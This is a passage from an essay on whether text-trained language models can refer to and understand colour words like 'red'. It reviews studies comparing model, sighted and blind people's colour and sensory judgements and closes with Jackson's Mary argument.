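In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, the physicist Joo Yull Rhee (2026) proposes that reference is more than a link between a word and a thing. Rhee accepts that people and models can inherit a word's reference from other people's use of it, but adds that speakers also need to know what to do with the word. For "Paris", this includes describing the city, telling it from Paris in Texas, drawing conclusions about it and accepting corrections. Rhee calls such an organised set of abilities and associations a *referential profile*. Profiles differ from person to person, since one speaker remembers a holiday and another has only seen a map, but they overlap enough for people to talk about the same city. On this view, a person's profile comes from perception, memory and conversation, while a model's comes only from the traces these leave in text.

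Rhee uses the mathematics of training to explain how a model could acquire a profile. Before it assigns probabilities, the model gives each possible next token v a score, z(v). The gradient of the loss L, which tells the training program how the loss changes with each score, is

∂L/∂z(v) = p(v) − 1 if v is the token that actually came next, and p(v) if it isn't

where p(v) is the probability that the model gave to v. Suppose the text reads "Paris is the capital of France" and the model gave "France" a probability of 0.6 and "fashion" 0.1. The gradients are −0.4 and 0.1. Training therefore pushes the score for "France" up and the score for "fashion" down, along with those of all the other tokens. After "Paris is the capital of", the text supports one continuation, and after "Paris, Texas" it supports others. Over very many examples, the weights come to separate the different contexts in which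 people write about Paris.

Rhee cites a finding by researchers at Anthropic as evidence that models contain something like profiles. They found a pattern of internal activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that was associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model's answers turned towards the bridge, so the pattern affected the output and wasn't just correlated with the topic. This shows that a model can organise what people have written about one object, but by itself it doesn't show what makes the pattern refer to the bridge.

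If Putnam was right about Twin Earth, a word's profile can't fix its reference. Before the discovery of chemistry, people on the two planets could have had identical profiles for "water", with the same descriptions, inferences and corrections, and their words would still have referred to different liquids. The profile describes what a speaker or a model can do with a word whose reference the chain of earlier uses has supplied, and Rhee doesn't claim that it replaces that chain.

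That is closer to what most people mean by understanding, and it comes in degrees. Luke's profile for "Peano" is almost empty. He might guess that Peano was a logician, but he couldn't say what else Peano did or notice that he has the wrong man. A historian of mathematics could do both, but Luke's use of the name refers to Peano just as well as the historian's. Externalism requires so little for reference because otherwise Luke's use of the name wouldn't refer to Peano. If a model's words refer in the same way, this gives the model no more understanding than Luke got from reading one false sentence. A current model could correct Luke about who proved the theorem, but that ability comes from what it has learned, and it would count towards understanding even if externalism were false.

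## The word "red" in models trained on text

A model's word "red" could refer to red, as Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano, even if the model had no information about how red differs from blue. Researchers have long measured how people see colours, and comparing a model's answers with those measurements can help settle whether the model has this information.

The experiments test three abilities: judging how colours relate to one another (red is closer to orange than to blue), stating the colours of things (male cardinals are red), and telling which of several patches is red. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. A book about cardinals could teach someone that the birds are red without explaining how red relates to orange, and a reader who knew both facts might still be unable to pick out a red patch.

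### A similarity correlation for four colour words

In many of these experiments, researchers ask people how similar each pair of colours is, get a similarity score for each pair from the model, and calculate how well the two lists agree. The imaginary ratings below cover the six pairs formed by four colours, on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). People's average rating is 0.3 and the model's is 0.6.

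| Pair | People | Model | People − 0.3 | Model − 0.6 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, orange | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| red, green | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| red, blue | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| orange, green | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| orange, blue | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| green, blue | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.22. The squares of the differences from the average add up to 0.36 for people and 0.16 for the model. The correlation is therefore

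r = 0.22 ÷ √(0.36 × 0.16) ≈ 0.92

A correlation of 1 would mean that the two lists rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relation. This model scores 0.92 even though it rates every pair as more similar than people do. Unlike people, it also rates red as closer to green than to blue, perhaps because "red" and "green" often appear together in writing about traffic lights. A model can therefore score high and still misjudge particular pairs. The correlation also measures only the relations among the colours, so it can't show that a person or model could recognise red on sight.

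### Colour words in BERT and GPT-3

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues applied this kind of test to three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Their human data recorded how 51 English speakers had named 330 colour chips. Each chip has a position in CIELAB, a colour space with one coordinate for lightness, one for red against green and one for blue against yellow. CIELAB was designed so that distances between colours roughly match the differences people perceive. They took the average position of the chips that people called "red" as the position of the word, and did the same for the 17 other most common colour words.

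The researchers took the models' vectors for the same 18 words, mostly from sentences such as "the skirt is red". They ranked the 153 pairs of words by closeness, once using the vectors and once using the colour space, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. With the words in sentences, the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA reached between 0.23 and 0.26. When the researchers shuffled the colours, no significant correlation remained. The models had therefore learned a little about how colours relate. FastText, a simpler method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23.

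Abdou and colleagues got much higher scores by fitting a linear map from the vectors to the colour space and testing it on chips they had held back. The score was the share of the variation in colour that the map explained, minus the share it could explain when the colours were shuffled. The best layers of the same two models scored 0.74 to 0.78. But this test helped the models, because the vector for a chip was an average of the vectors for the words that people had used for it. If 30 people called a chip "red" and 21 called it "orange", its vector lay between the vectors for those two words, wherever the model had put them. Some of the information about the chip's colour therefore came from the people who had looked at it, and would have been present even with arbitrary word vectors. This may be why plain counts of neighbouring words scored 0.70 to 0.72. The weaker result from the word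 pairs is therefore a better guide to what these models had learned.

In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether GPT-3 could name colours from their RGB codes, three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue light. Their prompt contained 60 examples of codes paired with names, such as 255, 165, 0 for orange, all from a limited part of the spectrum. The model then had to name codes from another part. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), the right name was among GPT-3's three most probable answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. The marking was strict, so "wine" counted as wrong if the listed name was "dark red".

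GPT-3 could have memorised a published list of colour codes and names. To check for this, Patel and Pavlick also reassigned the codes by a systematic rule that kept the relations among the colours the same. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that in a parallel test with positions in a grid, GPT-3 could handle rotated versions of the layout, while smaller models couldn't generalise even without the rotation.

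Good answers can come from very different internal workings. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, argues that we can learn little from a model's successes and failures until researchers have found the internal states behind them and shown that those states affect what the model does. Abdou and colleagues met only part of this standard, since they found colour structure in the vectors but no evidence that the models used it. Most later experiments have only asked models for ratings.

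### Matching colours without their names

A similarity correlation assumes from the start that "red" in one list goes with "red" in the other. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, dropped that assumption. They used similarity judgements for 93 colours, from people and from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and looked for the matching between the two sets that best preserved the similarities. Their program had no information about which colour was which. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* gives the quantity that this method makes as small as possible:

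Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² × Γᵢₖ × Γⱼₗ

Here Dᵢⱼ is the difference people see between colours i and j, D′ₖₗ is the difference between colours k and l according to the model, and Γᵢₖ is how strongly the matching pairs colour i with colour k. The sum runs over all combinations of i, j, k and l. If a matching pairs red and orange, which people find similar, with two colours that the model rates as very different, the squared difference is large and counts against the matching.

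The judgements of people with typical colour vision matched GPT-4's very closely, and GPT-3.5's less closely. If hues were evenly spaced around a circle, a learner could rotate the circle without changing any distance. Real colours seem to be spaced unevenly enough for relations alone to determine most of the matching, but a set of only four colours may not be. In the imaginary ratings above, swapping red with orange and green with blue at the same time leaves all six of people's ratings unchanged, so the method couldn't choose between the two matchings.

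The study of materials used the same method to compare people's visual judgments of materials with their verbal descriptions. The two agreed on broad categories but not on individual items. So for some visible properties, even people describing something they are looking at leave out much of what they can see.

### Colour codes as a separate causal path

The birdwatcher's phrase "bright red" depended on what she saw and how she chose to describe it. Suppose she also posts a photograph, and a web designer who likes the feathers copies their colour into the code of a page as #C41E3A. This hex code contains three two-digit numbers in base 16, equal to 196, 30 and 58 in ordinary notation, which specify how much red, green and blue light a screen should produce. The numbers came from the camera's sensor, which responded to light from the bird. If the page enters a training corpus, there is a causal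 path from the feathers to the model that doesn't include anyone's description of the colour.

Wavelengths in physics books work in a similar way, since they come from instruments that measure light. Human vision still influenced the design of color codes, because screens mix three colors of light to suit the three types of cone in the retina. But once the system exists, a code can record a difference between two reds that English has no words for.

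Codes also allow the relations among colours to be calculated. Pure red is (255, 0, 0), one standard orange is (255, 165, 0), and pure blue is (0, 0, 255). The distance from red to orange is 165, and the distance from red to blue is √(255² + 255²), or about 361, so arithmetic alone shows that red is closer to orange. A model that does well on a test that uses codes may have learned from what people have written about colour, or it may have compared the numbers.

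The best-known test of this kind is in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli and compared the averages of ten ratings with people's judgements. Each prompt included three example pairs with people's ratings. For colour, they took 14 wavelengths between 434 and 674 nanometres from an old experiment and converted them to hex codes.

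| Domain | Stimuli | Model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | 14 colours | GPT-4 | 0.84 |
| Consonants | 16 speech sounds | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 12 musical instruments | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

The three highest scores are for domains where a physical measurement specifies the stimulus. The models did much worse on flavours and instruments, which have only names. This difference fits the idea that numbers helped. (The score for consonants is better than it looks, because the agreement between two groups of people was only 0.63.) The models also rated two tones as especially similar if one had twice the frequency of the other (an octave), as Western listeners do, so they weren't just comparing the sizes of the numbers. They could have learned about octaves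 from writing about music.

Marjieh and colleagues then replaced the colour codes with other descriptions. GPT-4's correlation with people was 0.84 with hex codes, 0.79 with colour names and 0.53 with lists of words that people had associated with each colour. They concluded that GPT-4 didn't need to do arithmetic on the codes. But the names came from an online tool that converts codes to names, and included "guppie green", "vivid gamboge" and "blue bolt". Web pages that list such names usually print the code beside them, so GPT-4 could have recovered the codes from the names. The score for word associations is harder to explain this way.

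GPT-4 had also learned from images, so it is a poor example of a model trained on text. Its correlation exceeded the other models' average by similar amounts for colour (0.15), pitch (0.16), taste (0.16) and consonants (0.14), whereas the advantage should have been greatest for colour if images had taught it about colour. Pictures are unlikely to teach a model what a tone sounds like, so Marjieh and colleagues attribute the improvement to better training on text. When they showed GPT-4 pictures of the colour pairs, its correlation was 0.77, no higher than with names or codes, although the prompts with pictures didn't include the three examples.

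In another experiment, the models had to choose one of 15 names for each of 330 colours, again given as hex codes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, GPT-4 agreed with English speakers at 0.59, GPT-3.5 at 0.50 and GPT-3 at 0.39. English speakers in an earlier laboratory study agreed with those in the new one at about 0.74. GPT-4 chose "turquoise" as the main name for 46 colours, while people chose it for only 15. In Russian, GPT-4 divided light blue from dark blue as Russian speakers do, though the hex codes were the same as in English. It must have learned that boundary from how Russians write about colour.

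The naming experiment also contains the best evidence that the notation for a colour affects how well a model names it, whereas a person who can name colours by sight doesn't need a particular notation. When Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same colours in CIELAB coordinates, its similarity ratings remained good but its naming got worse. They suggest that GPT-4 had learned to name colours largely from hex codes, which are common in the source code of web pages.

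### The colours of things

Earlier models repeated the colours that people mention most, regardless of the colours things usually have. Larger models largely overcame this reporting bias, but the tests used only 11 colour words. In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) tested associations between 71 colours and 70 concepts, from "strawberry" and "bird" to "justice" and "above". People rated how strongly they associated a coloured square with each word. GPT-4 was given a hex code instead of the square.

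For each concept, the researchers calculated how well GPT-4's ratings of the 71 colours correlated with people's. The average correlation was 0.71, or 0.73 when they averaged ten ratings for each colour. Between two groups of people, it was 0.93. Correlations for individual concepts ranged from 0.08 to 0.93. GPT-4 did well on "lion" and "peach" and badly on "bird" and "shoes". Most people associate lions with a narrow range of colours, while birds come in nearly every colour, so there is less of a pattern to match. After accounting for this, the researchers found that abstract concepts weren't especially hard. GPT-4 did well on "love", for example, which has strong associations with a few colours.

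Mukherjee and colleagues point out that a model could learn such associations from code. Programs for drawing pictures on web pages specify exact colours, and the text around them often describes what the picture shows. If a page about fruit contains code for drawing a strawberry, the word "strawberry" and the code for its colour appear in the same document. The model could connect them even if nobody had written that strawberries are red. It would still be learning from text, but the code specifies the colour more precisely than the word "red" does.

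The associations were good enough for practical use. When the researchers chose colours for bar charts using ratings from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, people matched the bars to the right concepts 81% of the time without a key. In an earlier experiment, which used colours chosen from people's own ratings, participants did so 66% of the time. The two experiments had different participants and, judging by the dates the paper gives for its materials, were about five years apart, so the difference may not be due to the colours alone.

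GPT-4V's ratings of coloured squares correlated with people's at 0.76, which was not significantly higher than GPT-4's best score with colour codes. When GPT-4V received both the square and the code, the correlation was 0.80. Mukherjee and colleagues also compared two small open models with 4 billion weights each, Qwen-3 and its image-trained relative Qwen-3-VL. Qwen-3 had an average correlation of 0.39, and Qwen-3-VL had an average of 0.50. The researchers attribute the difference to learning from text and images jointly. But Qwen-3-VL also received coloured squares in its prompts, while Qwen-3 received only codes, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from training rather than the better prompt.

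Colour metaphors are a harder test, because a new metaphor has no stock interpretation to copy. In *Statistical or Embodied?* (2025), Ethan Nadler, Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues compared colour-seeing adults, colour-blind adults, painters and ChatGPT. The colour-seeing and colour-blind adults chose very similar colours for words without an established colour. ChatGPT's choices were consistent when repeated but differed considerably from people's. It often failed to explain a new metaphor coherently, or to reverse its own associations when asked. Painters did best with new metaphors, which the researchers took as evidence that handling colour helps people to reason about it. But painters also read and talk about colour more than most people, so their advantage could come partly from language. Most colour-blind people also see some colours, so their results don't show that words alone are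 enough to learn colour associations.

### Ratings of smell, touch and movement

Colour has more names, codes and literature than other kinds of experience. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,400 words. The ratings covered six senses, including smell, touch and the inner sense of the body, and movements of five body parts. For a somewhat larger set of words, they also covered seven features not directly about sensation or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a word's meaning is. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini from 2023 or soon after.

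One question Xu and colleagues asked the models was how much "human beings" experience a flower by smelling it. They specified "human beings" because the models had kept answering that they had no body. A model can correctly answer "a great deal" without any information about what a flower smells like. The ratings therefore measure whether a model can tell which senses matter for a concept, which requires much less than knowing what those senses reveal.

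Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. For features that weren't sensory or motor, 16 of 28 comparisons showed no evidence that the model did worse. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six involved GPT-4. To explain the poor results on movement, they suggest that people may seldom write about which muscles they use, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body than knowledge of colour does.

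The models that had learned from images did better, and the improvement was greatest for features connected with sight. How closely a feature was connected with sight explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and 26% in Gemini's over PaLM. But Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these pairs of models differed in more than whether they had learned from images. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, which learned from text alone, performed about as well as GPT-4, so a model can evidently reach that level on these ratings without images. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025), a commentary on the study, suggests running the same test on models that learn from sounds.

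Newer models change part of the result. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, had 21 models rate 751 nouns for their connection with colour, taste or smell, touch, visual form, sound and other qualities. The table gives the correlations with people's ratings for seven of them. "Internal" covers emotion, thought and moral value, and "movement" covers only self-motion.

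| Model | Training data | Senses | Movement | Internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | text and images | 0.889 | 0.189 | 0.750 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | text and images | 0.868 | 0.393 | 0.779 |
| GPT-5.4 | text and images | 0.846 | 0.432 | 0.733 |
| Qwen3 8B | text | 0.807 | 0.375 | 0.717 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | text | 0.729 | 0.495 | 0.754 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | text and images | 0.300 | 0.557 | 0.693 |
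| Llama 3.1 8B | text | −0.161 | 0.528 | 0.736 |

The strongest models now match people better on the senses than on emotion and thought, the reverse of what Xu and colleagues found. Training on images doesn't seem to be the reason, since Qwen3 8B did far better than its image-trained relative. Size helps, as a comparison of the two Llama models shows. Models are still weak on movement, where larger ones are often no better than small ones. The two studies used different words, questions and raters, so it isn't clear how much of the change is due to the models. Chlapanis and colleagues give two figures for the highest average correlation a model could be expected to reach, 0.89 in the main text and 0.78 in an appendix. The best model scored 0.76, which is clearly below the first figure but almost at the second.

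The same models did much worse when they weren't asked for this information directly. When asked to list four properties or situations for each of 293 abstract nouns, they gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer feelings. The best correlation with people's pattern of answers was about 0.37, compared with an expected 0.97 between two groups of people. Large models had no clear advantage over small ones. A model can apparently have information about which experiences go with a word but not use it unless prompted to.

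Developers can also supply the missing ratings directly. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a recent finding that fine-tuning a model on some of people's sensory and motor ratings substantially improved its performance. The ratings are numbers that people produced by thinking about their own bodies. They work somewhat like colour codes measured by an instrument, because they add a kind of detail to the text that people seldom write down.

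### Telling which patch is red

An experiment that uses only text can't test whether a model recognises red, because a coloured patch isn't text. A hex code can replace the patch only after a camera or a person has converted the colour into the code. A model that correctly names the colour of #C41E3A has recognised a code, much as someone might know that light of 650 nanometres is red without being able to pick it out by sight.

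The code can nevertheless connect a model to a particular bird. Suppose the birdwatcher finds a feather under the feeder, measures it with a colour meter and types the reading into a chatbot, which answers "red". The reading and the answer would have been different if the feather had come from a blue jay, so the answer depends on that feather as well as on what people have written about cardinals. The meter and the model together can sort feathers by colour, but the model only supplies the names.

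The pair would still lack the child's colour constancy. A meter with its own lamp gives the same reading for the bird at noon and at sunset, but a camera's reading changes because the light at sunset is redder. The model can't correct for this from the bird's colour code alone. It would also need the code for the snow around the bird.

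## The word "red" for people born blind, and for Mary in the black-and-white room

People born blind can use a colour meter too, such as a phone app that photographs a shirt and announces that it is red. Without such a device, they can't detect redness, because no sense except sight responds to the colour of light. Their knowledge of red comes from other people's speech and writing and from their own reasoning. This makes them the nearest human comparison to a text-trained model, at least for "red". The comparison is weaker for "bird", since someone who has never seen a bird can hear a blackbird sing or hold a hen.

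In the seventeenth century, the philosopher John Locke described a blind man who, after thinking hard about colours, said that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. The neuroscientist Marina Bedny says that people since Locke have commonly had the intuition that a blind person could learn that tomatoes are "red" as an isolated fact but would miss any deeper understanding of colour (quoted in National Eye Institute, 2021). Bedny and her colleagues have tested this in several experiments.

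### What blind adults know about animals

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 adults born blind with 20 sighted adults. Participants sorted cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or in print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each of the 435 pairs of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that had put both in the same pile. They correlated the two groups' figures.

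They also measured how easy each feature is to describe, using the labels that sighted participants gave their piles. The measure, Simpson's diversity index, is

D = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) ÷ N(N − 1)

where N is the total number of words people used and nᵢ is the number of times they used word i. D is the chance that two words drawn at random from the list are the same. If 10 people call an animal "white", 6 call it "pale" and 4 call it "cream", D is 132 ÷ 380, or about 0.35.

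| Sorted by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted participants agreed less about the animals' colour than about other aspects of their appearance. Sighted participants consistently made piles of white, pink, grey and black animals, while the blind participants' piles showed no such pattern. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, the two groups should have agreed most about colour, because it is the easiest to describe.

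Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that pigeons are birds can work out that they have feathers, and 90% of the blind participants said so. The same reasoning sometimes misled them. Most land mammals have fur, and 45% of the blind participants wrongly said that rhinos do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe differs most in shape, 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird, while 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot. In one case, inference was more accurate than sight. Sharks are fish, and 55% of blind participants correctly said that they have scales, compared with 20% of sighted participants. Shark scales are too fine to see easily.

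An animal's colour is harder to infer from its kind, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. But the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. People may seldom mention animals' colours, even though they could do so in a word. Reporting bias makes this plausible, because sighted people have little reason to tell each other that crows are black. Kim and colleagues also can't exclude an explanation based on Locke. A blind person who hears that something is round can connect the word to things they have touched, but they have no such memory to connect to "white".

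*Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (2025) later found a similar difference for birds. Blind and sighted people judged how similar pairs such as "crow" and "dove" are, and the two groups agreed less about birds than about mammals or places. The blind participants tended to rate birds as more alike, perhaps because sighted city-dwellers rely heavily on looks to tell birds apart. Whether blind and sighted ornithologists would agree more is an open question.

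A person can apparently know that bananas and lemons are both yellow without treating this as a similarity between them. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study by Connolly and colleagues, in which most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately but didn't use colour when sorting them into groups.

### Why two bananas match and two cars may not

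Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 blind and 19 sighted people about the colours of ordinary objects. The blind participants agreed with one another about the colours much less than the sighted participants did. Only about half of the blind participants called bananas yellow, while all the sighted participants did.

The researchers then asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely two randomly picked things of the same kind were to have the same colour. Both groups gave high ratings to natural things such as lemons and low ratings to cars. They also gave high ratings to stop signs, whose colour matters to their function. As a control, the researchers asked whether two people would do the same thing with an object. Participants gave high ratings to manufactured objects and low ones to natural things, so they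 weren't just assuming that natural things are more uniform in every way.

Blind participants might have remembered hearing about lemons and cars, so the researchers also asked about invented objects. In their statistical model of the ratings for real objects, the gap between natural things and ordinary manufactured ones was 4.3 log-odds for sighted people and 3.3 for blind people. For invented objects, it was 2.4 for both groups. Sighted people may have drawn on memories of seeing lemons, but nobody had memories of the invented objects, so everyone had to reason about them.

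Participants also explained why things have the colours they do, and four coders classified the explanations without knowing which group each came from. Both groups mentioned growth and evolution for natural things, and people's needs and tastes for manufactured ones. Trott gives the example of polar bears in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*. Nearly all the sighted participants said that white fur hides a bear in the snow. Some blind participants thought polar bears were black and explained that black absorbs heat in a cold climate. Their reasoning was sensible, and a polar bear's skin is black, but they were wrong about the fur.

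This is hard to reconcile with Locke's view, because someone who had learned only isolated facts about colour couldn't give such an explanation. It also shows that a person can get a fact wrong and still understand how such facts come about.

### Comparing blind people with GPT-4

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 to estimate how many colours various manufactured objects were likely to have. The objects came in 30 pairs with similar shapes. In each pair, one object, such as a fairy-tale book, works better with many colours, and the other, such as an instruction manual, doesn't.

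The table shows how closely their answers agreed. The last column compares differences within pairs, such as the estimate for the fairy-tale book minus the estimate for the manual. That column uses group averages, while the middle column averages the correlations of individual participants, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

| Comparison | All 60 objects | Differences within the 30 pairs |
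|---|---|---|
| Sighted and other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind and sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 and blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 and sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 |

Blind and sighted participants both estimated more colours for objects that other people had rated as benefiting more from having many colours (correlations of 0.84 for sighted and 0.82 for blind participants). One blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours attract a child's attention. Sighted participants more often mentioned books they owned.

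Hauptman and colleagues conclude that blind people and GPT-4 learn about appearance in partly different ways, because blind people's differences within pairs correlated with sighted people's, while GPT-4's didn't reliably. But GPT-4's differences matched blind people's fairly well, as one might expect of two learners that had never seen the objects. Thirty pairs are too few to draw firm conclusions from either result. One of GPT-4's estimates, for scrapbooking tape, was also nearly five standard deviations above its average. Hauptman and colleagues describe this version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, whereas Marjieh and colleagues treated GPT-4 as having learned from images too.

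The researchers leave open whether GPT-4 reasons about what an object's makers intend or relies on its much larger store of remembered text. It certainly has the advantage in memory, giving "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls, a kind of salamander, whereas half the blind participants in the earlier research didn't call polar bears white.

### Which colour words are alike

Blind people also know how colours relate to each other. Saysani, Corballis and Corballis (2018), in *Colour Envisioned*, studied this with colour terms. Saysani's thesis, *How the Blind “See” Colour* (2017), describes the method, multidimensional scaling. Participants judge how similar pairs of colour words are, and a program places the words on a map so that the distances match the judgements as closely as possible. In its simplest form, it minimises

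Σ (dᵢⱼ − δᵢⱼ)²

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between words i and j on the map, δᵢⱼ is how different people say they are, and the sum runs over all pairs. If people judge red close to orange and far from green, the program puts the words in those positions.

Blind people's colour maps resemble those of sighted people, though their judgements vary more from person to person. *Consensus Paper*, a joint review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle.

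Blind people also share some associations between colours and other senses. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) notes that people link red with heat partly because they have seen glowing embers, yet many people born blind make very similar links. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) reports that people who lost their sight early also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. In *How the Blind Hear Colour* (Saysani, 2019), blind and sighted people chose similar musical tones for most colour names, but the blind participants didn't distinguish red from green. Locke's blind man, who compared scarlet to the sound of a trumpet, perhaps made a better guess than Locke allowed.

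### Two ways the brain stores colour

These results raise the question of whether sighted people have two kinds of knowledge about colour. Wang, Men and colleagues (2020), in *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain*, compared brain activity in sighted people and people born blind. The reasoning is that if a brain region stores the colours of objects, its activity for a strawberry should be more like its activity for a tomato than for a cucumber. The researchers found that a region near the front of the left temporal lobe carried information about objects' colours in both groups, while other regions did so only in sighted people. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* describes the same division, in which both groups have a code derived from language and sighted people also have a sensory one.

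In brain scans of people born blind, Alfonso Caramazza and his colleagues found that "red" activated the same areas as "justice" (Harvard Gazette, 2019). In sighted people, sensory and abstract concepts involve different regions, according to *How do blind people who've never seen colour, think about colour?* (Young, 2019). Caramazza cautioned that the findings weren't definitive.

If this is right, a sighted person who says that cardinals are red may be drawing on a code that doesn't depend on sight, even while looking at one. A text-trained model might have a comparable code, though the scans don't show that it does. They also don't show that the sensory code is unnecessary for sighted people.

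### Where the comparison with models breaks down

Blind people's success shows that a learner can acquire a lot of information about colour without seeing it. Trott warns against treating this as evidence that text is enough for a model, as some readers do, and credits Emily Bender with a longer argument that the analogy between blind people and models is bad.

Someone born blind has felt heat, so when they learn that red is a warm colour, they already know what warmth feels like. They have also felt weight and rough bark and heard trumpets, so they know what it is to perceive something and can think of sight as another sense that tells people about things at a distance. A text-trained model learned the word "warm" from text, just as it learned "red".

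Conversation also connects a blind child to particular red things. The child can hold up a cup, ask what colour it is and learn that it is red. Kim and colleagues recount the case of Kelli, a blind four-year-old studied by Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman. Kelli knew that her dog was golden, that grass was green and that people can perceive colours only with their eyes. She could stroke the dog while someone told her its colour. A language model in its initial training can't touch a dog or ask what colour it is.

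*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that in people born blind, the occipital lobe, which handles vision in sighted people, responds to language and other demanding mental tasks. People who have never seen an animal also have brain areas that specialise in living things. Evolution may have prepared the brain to organise knowledge in this way, whichever senses supply it. If so, what blind people learn without sight depends partly on an evolutionary history that language models do not share.

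The studies show that people can learn about colour without sight. They can't show that a learner needs no senses at all, because every participant had several. They also don't test knowledge of what it is like to see red, which someone blind from birth doesn't gain by learning facts about colour, such as that polar bears are white.

### Mary leaves the room

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist with normal eyes who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and has seen only black, white and grey. From books and a black-and-white television, she has learned every physical fact about colour vision, including how surfaces reflect light, how the eye and brain respond and what makes people say "red". One day she leaves the room and sees something red.

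Jackson argued that:

1. Before she leaves, Mary knows all the physical facts about seeing red.
2. When she sees red, she learns something new, namely what it is like to see it.
3. So there is a fact about seeing red that isn't a physical fact.

If the conclusion is true, physicalism, the view that all facts are physical, is false. Like a person born blind, Mary has learned about red from others, but she knows far more science, and her eyes and brain will let her see red as soon as she encounters it.

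Daniel Dennett denied the second step. He imagined pranksters greeting Mary with a blue banana. She recognizes the trick at once, because she already knows exactly how her brain would react to blue and to yellow. Most people find this hard to accept, but our intuitions about Mary may be unreliable, because nobody has ever known every physical fact about anything. Most physicalists accept that Mary gains something but deny that it is a new fact.

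Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis argued that when Mary first sees red, she gains the ability to recognise it on sight, remember it and imagine it. These are skills, like riding a bicycle, that she couldn't learn from a list of facts. But knowing what an experience is like doesn't seem to require all these abilities. Someone looking at one exact shade of red knows how it looks, yet a minute later may be unable to tell it apart from similar shades or imagine it precisely.

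Earl Conee proposed instead that Mary gains *acquaintance* with red. Someone may read everything about Venice and still not know the city as a visitor does, and for Conee, going there needn't involve learning a further fact about it. Martine Nida-Rümelin described a case that challenges this view. Marianna, who has also lived without colour, moves to a room with coloured patches on the wall but no familiar objects. She is now acquainted with red and blue but doesn't know which of them other people see when they look at the sky, and she might guess wrong. When she goes outside and finds out, she seems to learn a fact, although she was already acquainted with both colours.

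The third reply is that Mary gains a *phenomenal concept*, a concept of an experience that, on some views, only someone who has had the experience can have. Brian Loar was one of its main defenders. In the room, Mary knew that people who look at tomatoes are in a certain brain state. Outside, she thinks of the same state in a new way, as "this" experience. She now has two ways of thinking about one thing, as in Frege's example of the morning star and the evening star. Marianna's discovery would then be that her new concept refers to a state she had already read about.

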